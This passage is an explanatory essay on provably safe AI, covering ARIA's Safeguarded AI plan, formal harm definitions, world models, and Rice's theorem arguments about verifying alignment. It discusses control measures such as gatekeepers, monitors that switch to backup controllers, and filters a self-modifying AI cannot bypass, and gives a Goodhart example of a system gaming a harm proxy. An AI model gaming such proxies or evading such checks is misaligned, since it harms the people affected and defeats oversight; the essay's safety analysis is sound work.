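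The programme also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement less likely and made cybersecurity the first application in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. The plan's main precedent is conventional software that predates the proposal. An American defence programme used formally verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, in real vehicles such as a manned helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by testers.

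The toolkit and its demonstrations are still goals in the revised plan. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency was accepting proposals for new projects until 31 October 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Such a firewall would be valuable, but its requirement is narrow and concerns software, so it would be little evidence that the approach can handle a requirement like "do not cause serious harm".

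### Trying to define harm

An appendix to the 2024 proposal gives a formal definition of harm. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility d, which represents what would normally happen. An action that leads to an outcome with utility u causes harm if

u < d, and some other action would have led to an outcome with utility above u

Suppose a medical system recommends drug A and the patient's outcome has a utility of 0.6. Drug B would have led to 0.9. Untreated patients usually reach 0.5, while patients with a good doctor reach 0.7. The system caused no harm if the default is no treatment, but it did if the default is a good doctor. The formula is exact, but its result depends on which default somebody chooses. Somebody must also choose the utilities and a threshold for "serious". Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and acknowledge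 that harm is a vague concept with disputed borderline cases.

A proxy that is easier to measure can fail once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, hospital admissions may be a reasonable measure of harm in ordinary conditions, but a system could reduce them by discouraging sick people from seeking help.

### A list that nobody can show to be complete

A developer who can't define harm can still list forbidden cases. For example, a household robot's first rule might be never to hit anyone. A tester finds that the robot leaves hot pans within a child's reach, so the developer adds a rule against that. The robot then follows both rules by locking the kitchen, which traps someone inside, so the developer adds a third rule. If each rule is stated formally and the world model is good enough, a verifier may be able to prove that the robot follows them all.

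However, no verifier can prove that the list is complete. Checking whether any harmful outcome is missing would require a formula for "harmful", and a developer who had that formula would use it instead of the list.

Counterexample-guided repair also adds constraints one at a time, but its verifier can prove that no violations remain. When requirements have no agreed formal statement, people have to look for the missing cases themselves, perhaps with AI tools that suggest surprising examples, as Ammann proposes. If they find none, they may still have overlooked some.

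CEGAR's test for spurious counterexamples also has no equivalent here. Suppose a verifier reports that the robot breaks a rule by leaving a warm plate on a low table. Running the robot can confirm that it leaves the plate there, but a person has to judge whether the robot is dangerous or the rule is too strict. A person also has to recognise harm that breaks no rule, and people may disagree about it. Katz and colleagues made a simpler judgement of this kind when they blamed a violated aircraft property instead of the networks.

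Listing what is allowed avoids the problem of missing cases. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro suggests that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The machine won't make anything the board hasn't considered, so an omission blocks a useful sequence instead of permitting a dangerous one. The board can still approve a harmful sequence by mistake. This approach suits tasks with few enough permitted actions to list, which excludes most of what a chatbot does. Ammann doesn't consider the proposal promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

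Better automated provers won't solve this problem. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people still have to audit.

### Modelling the physical world

A world model can also be wrong, although observations can reveal its errors. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that models will soon be good enough for the AI threats that matter most. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

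Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating them would also require detailed data about their initial state. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

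Ammann replies that a proof needs a sound model, which can be much less precise. A verifier could show that a virus cannot infect people by comparing every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as any over-approximation rules out some safe behaviour. Ammann acknowledges that a full defence built on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

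The test doesn't require simulating a body, but it checks a narrower requirement than "harmless". Dickson mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a test for viral entry would not detect.

Soundness alone is easy, since a model that allows every outcome is sound but cannot be used to prove anything. It is harder to tighten the model without excluding something that can happen. A verifier has a neural network's exact weights, so it can prove that each refinement is still an over-approximation. Nobody has an equally complete description of the world, so confidence in a refined world model has to come from scientific evidence.

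Dickson also claims that most advocates of the approach expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objects that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm. That limit depends on the model too. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a proof over n steps with a model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

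(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000, which supports Dickson's view that guarantees may cover only short periods.

Ammann proposes pairing the AI system with a simpler backup controller. The verifier checks only that the next few steps leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. A monitor also compares predictions with measurements and switches to the backup if they diverge. This shortens the proof about the AI system, but someone still has to prove that the backup works, and that proof also depends on a model.

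Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson thinks users would need continuous physical inspections to rule this out, while Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only replaces one problem with another, because developers then have to show that the world model matches reality. This objection is serious for open-ended tasks but weaker for electricity grids, where engineers already have good models. Dickson also expects verified software to make infrastructure safer. The remaining dispute is largely about how many important problems are as well modelled as electricity grids, and whether AI will help people build models for the others in time.

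### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue from Rice's theorem that general guarantees about AI safety are mathematically impossible. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can tell whether any given program will ever print a forbidden message. Suppose one could. For any program P that prints nothing, we could build a new program that runs P and then prints the message. The new program would print it only if P eventually stops, so the algorithm could tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a similar argument to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

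The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about a particular system, such as one ReLU network on a bounded region or a transformer with a finite number of possible inputs.

Developers can also build programs they can prove safe. A gatekeeper that requires a proof will reject some safe programs, because some have no proof in its rules of logic. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in those rules and print the forbidden message if it finds one. If the rules are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no proof in those rules can show this. That program has little practical use, and a developer whose useful program is rejected can try to write a provably safe one that does the same job.

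Max Tegmark describes a small example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and researchers proved that the algorithm works for all numbers. The proof covers the extracted algorithm, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the code instead of the network.

The 2024 paper recommends building AI systems that always halt. Halting alone doesn't ensure that a verifier can decide whether a system is safe if inputs can have any size. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program, P, for n steps and print the forbidden message only if P has stopped by then. It always halts, but deciding whether it is safe for every n means deciding whether P ever stops. If an always-halting system has a finite set of inputs, a verifier could in principle check them all.

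In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that finite systems don't solve the problem either. He accepts that a verifier can check a fixed finite system at one moment. But he expects a general AI to modify itself, and no algorithm can decide for every such system whether its next version will still be safe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

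This conclusion is too strong. A fixed filter that an AI system cannot alter or bypass will permanently block every message on a list, however much the system rewrites itself or changes its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita treats such containment as a sacrifice, for example of the system's freedom to modify itself. If so, his result describes what must be given up for a lasting guarantee, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

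Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether the filter's list covers every serious harm. It applies only to properties with an exact definition.
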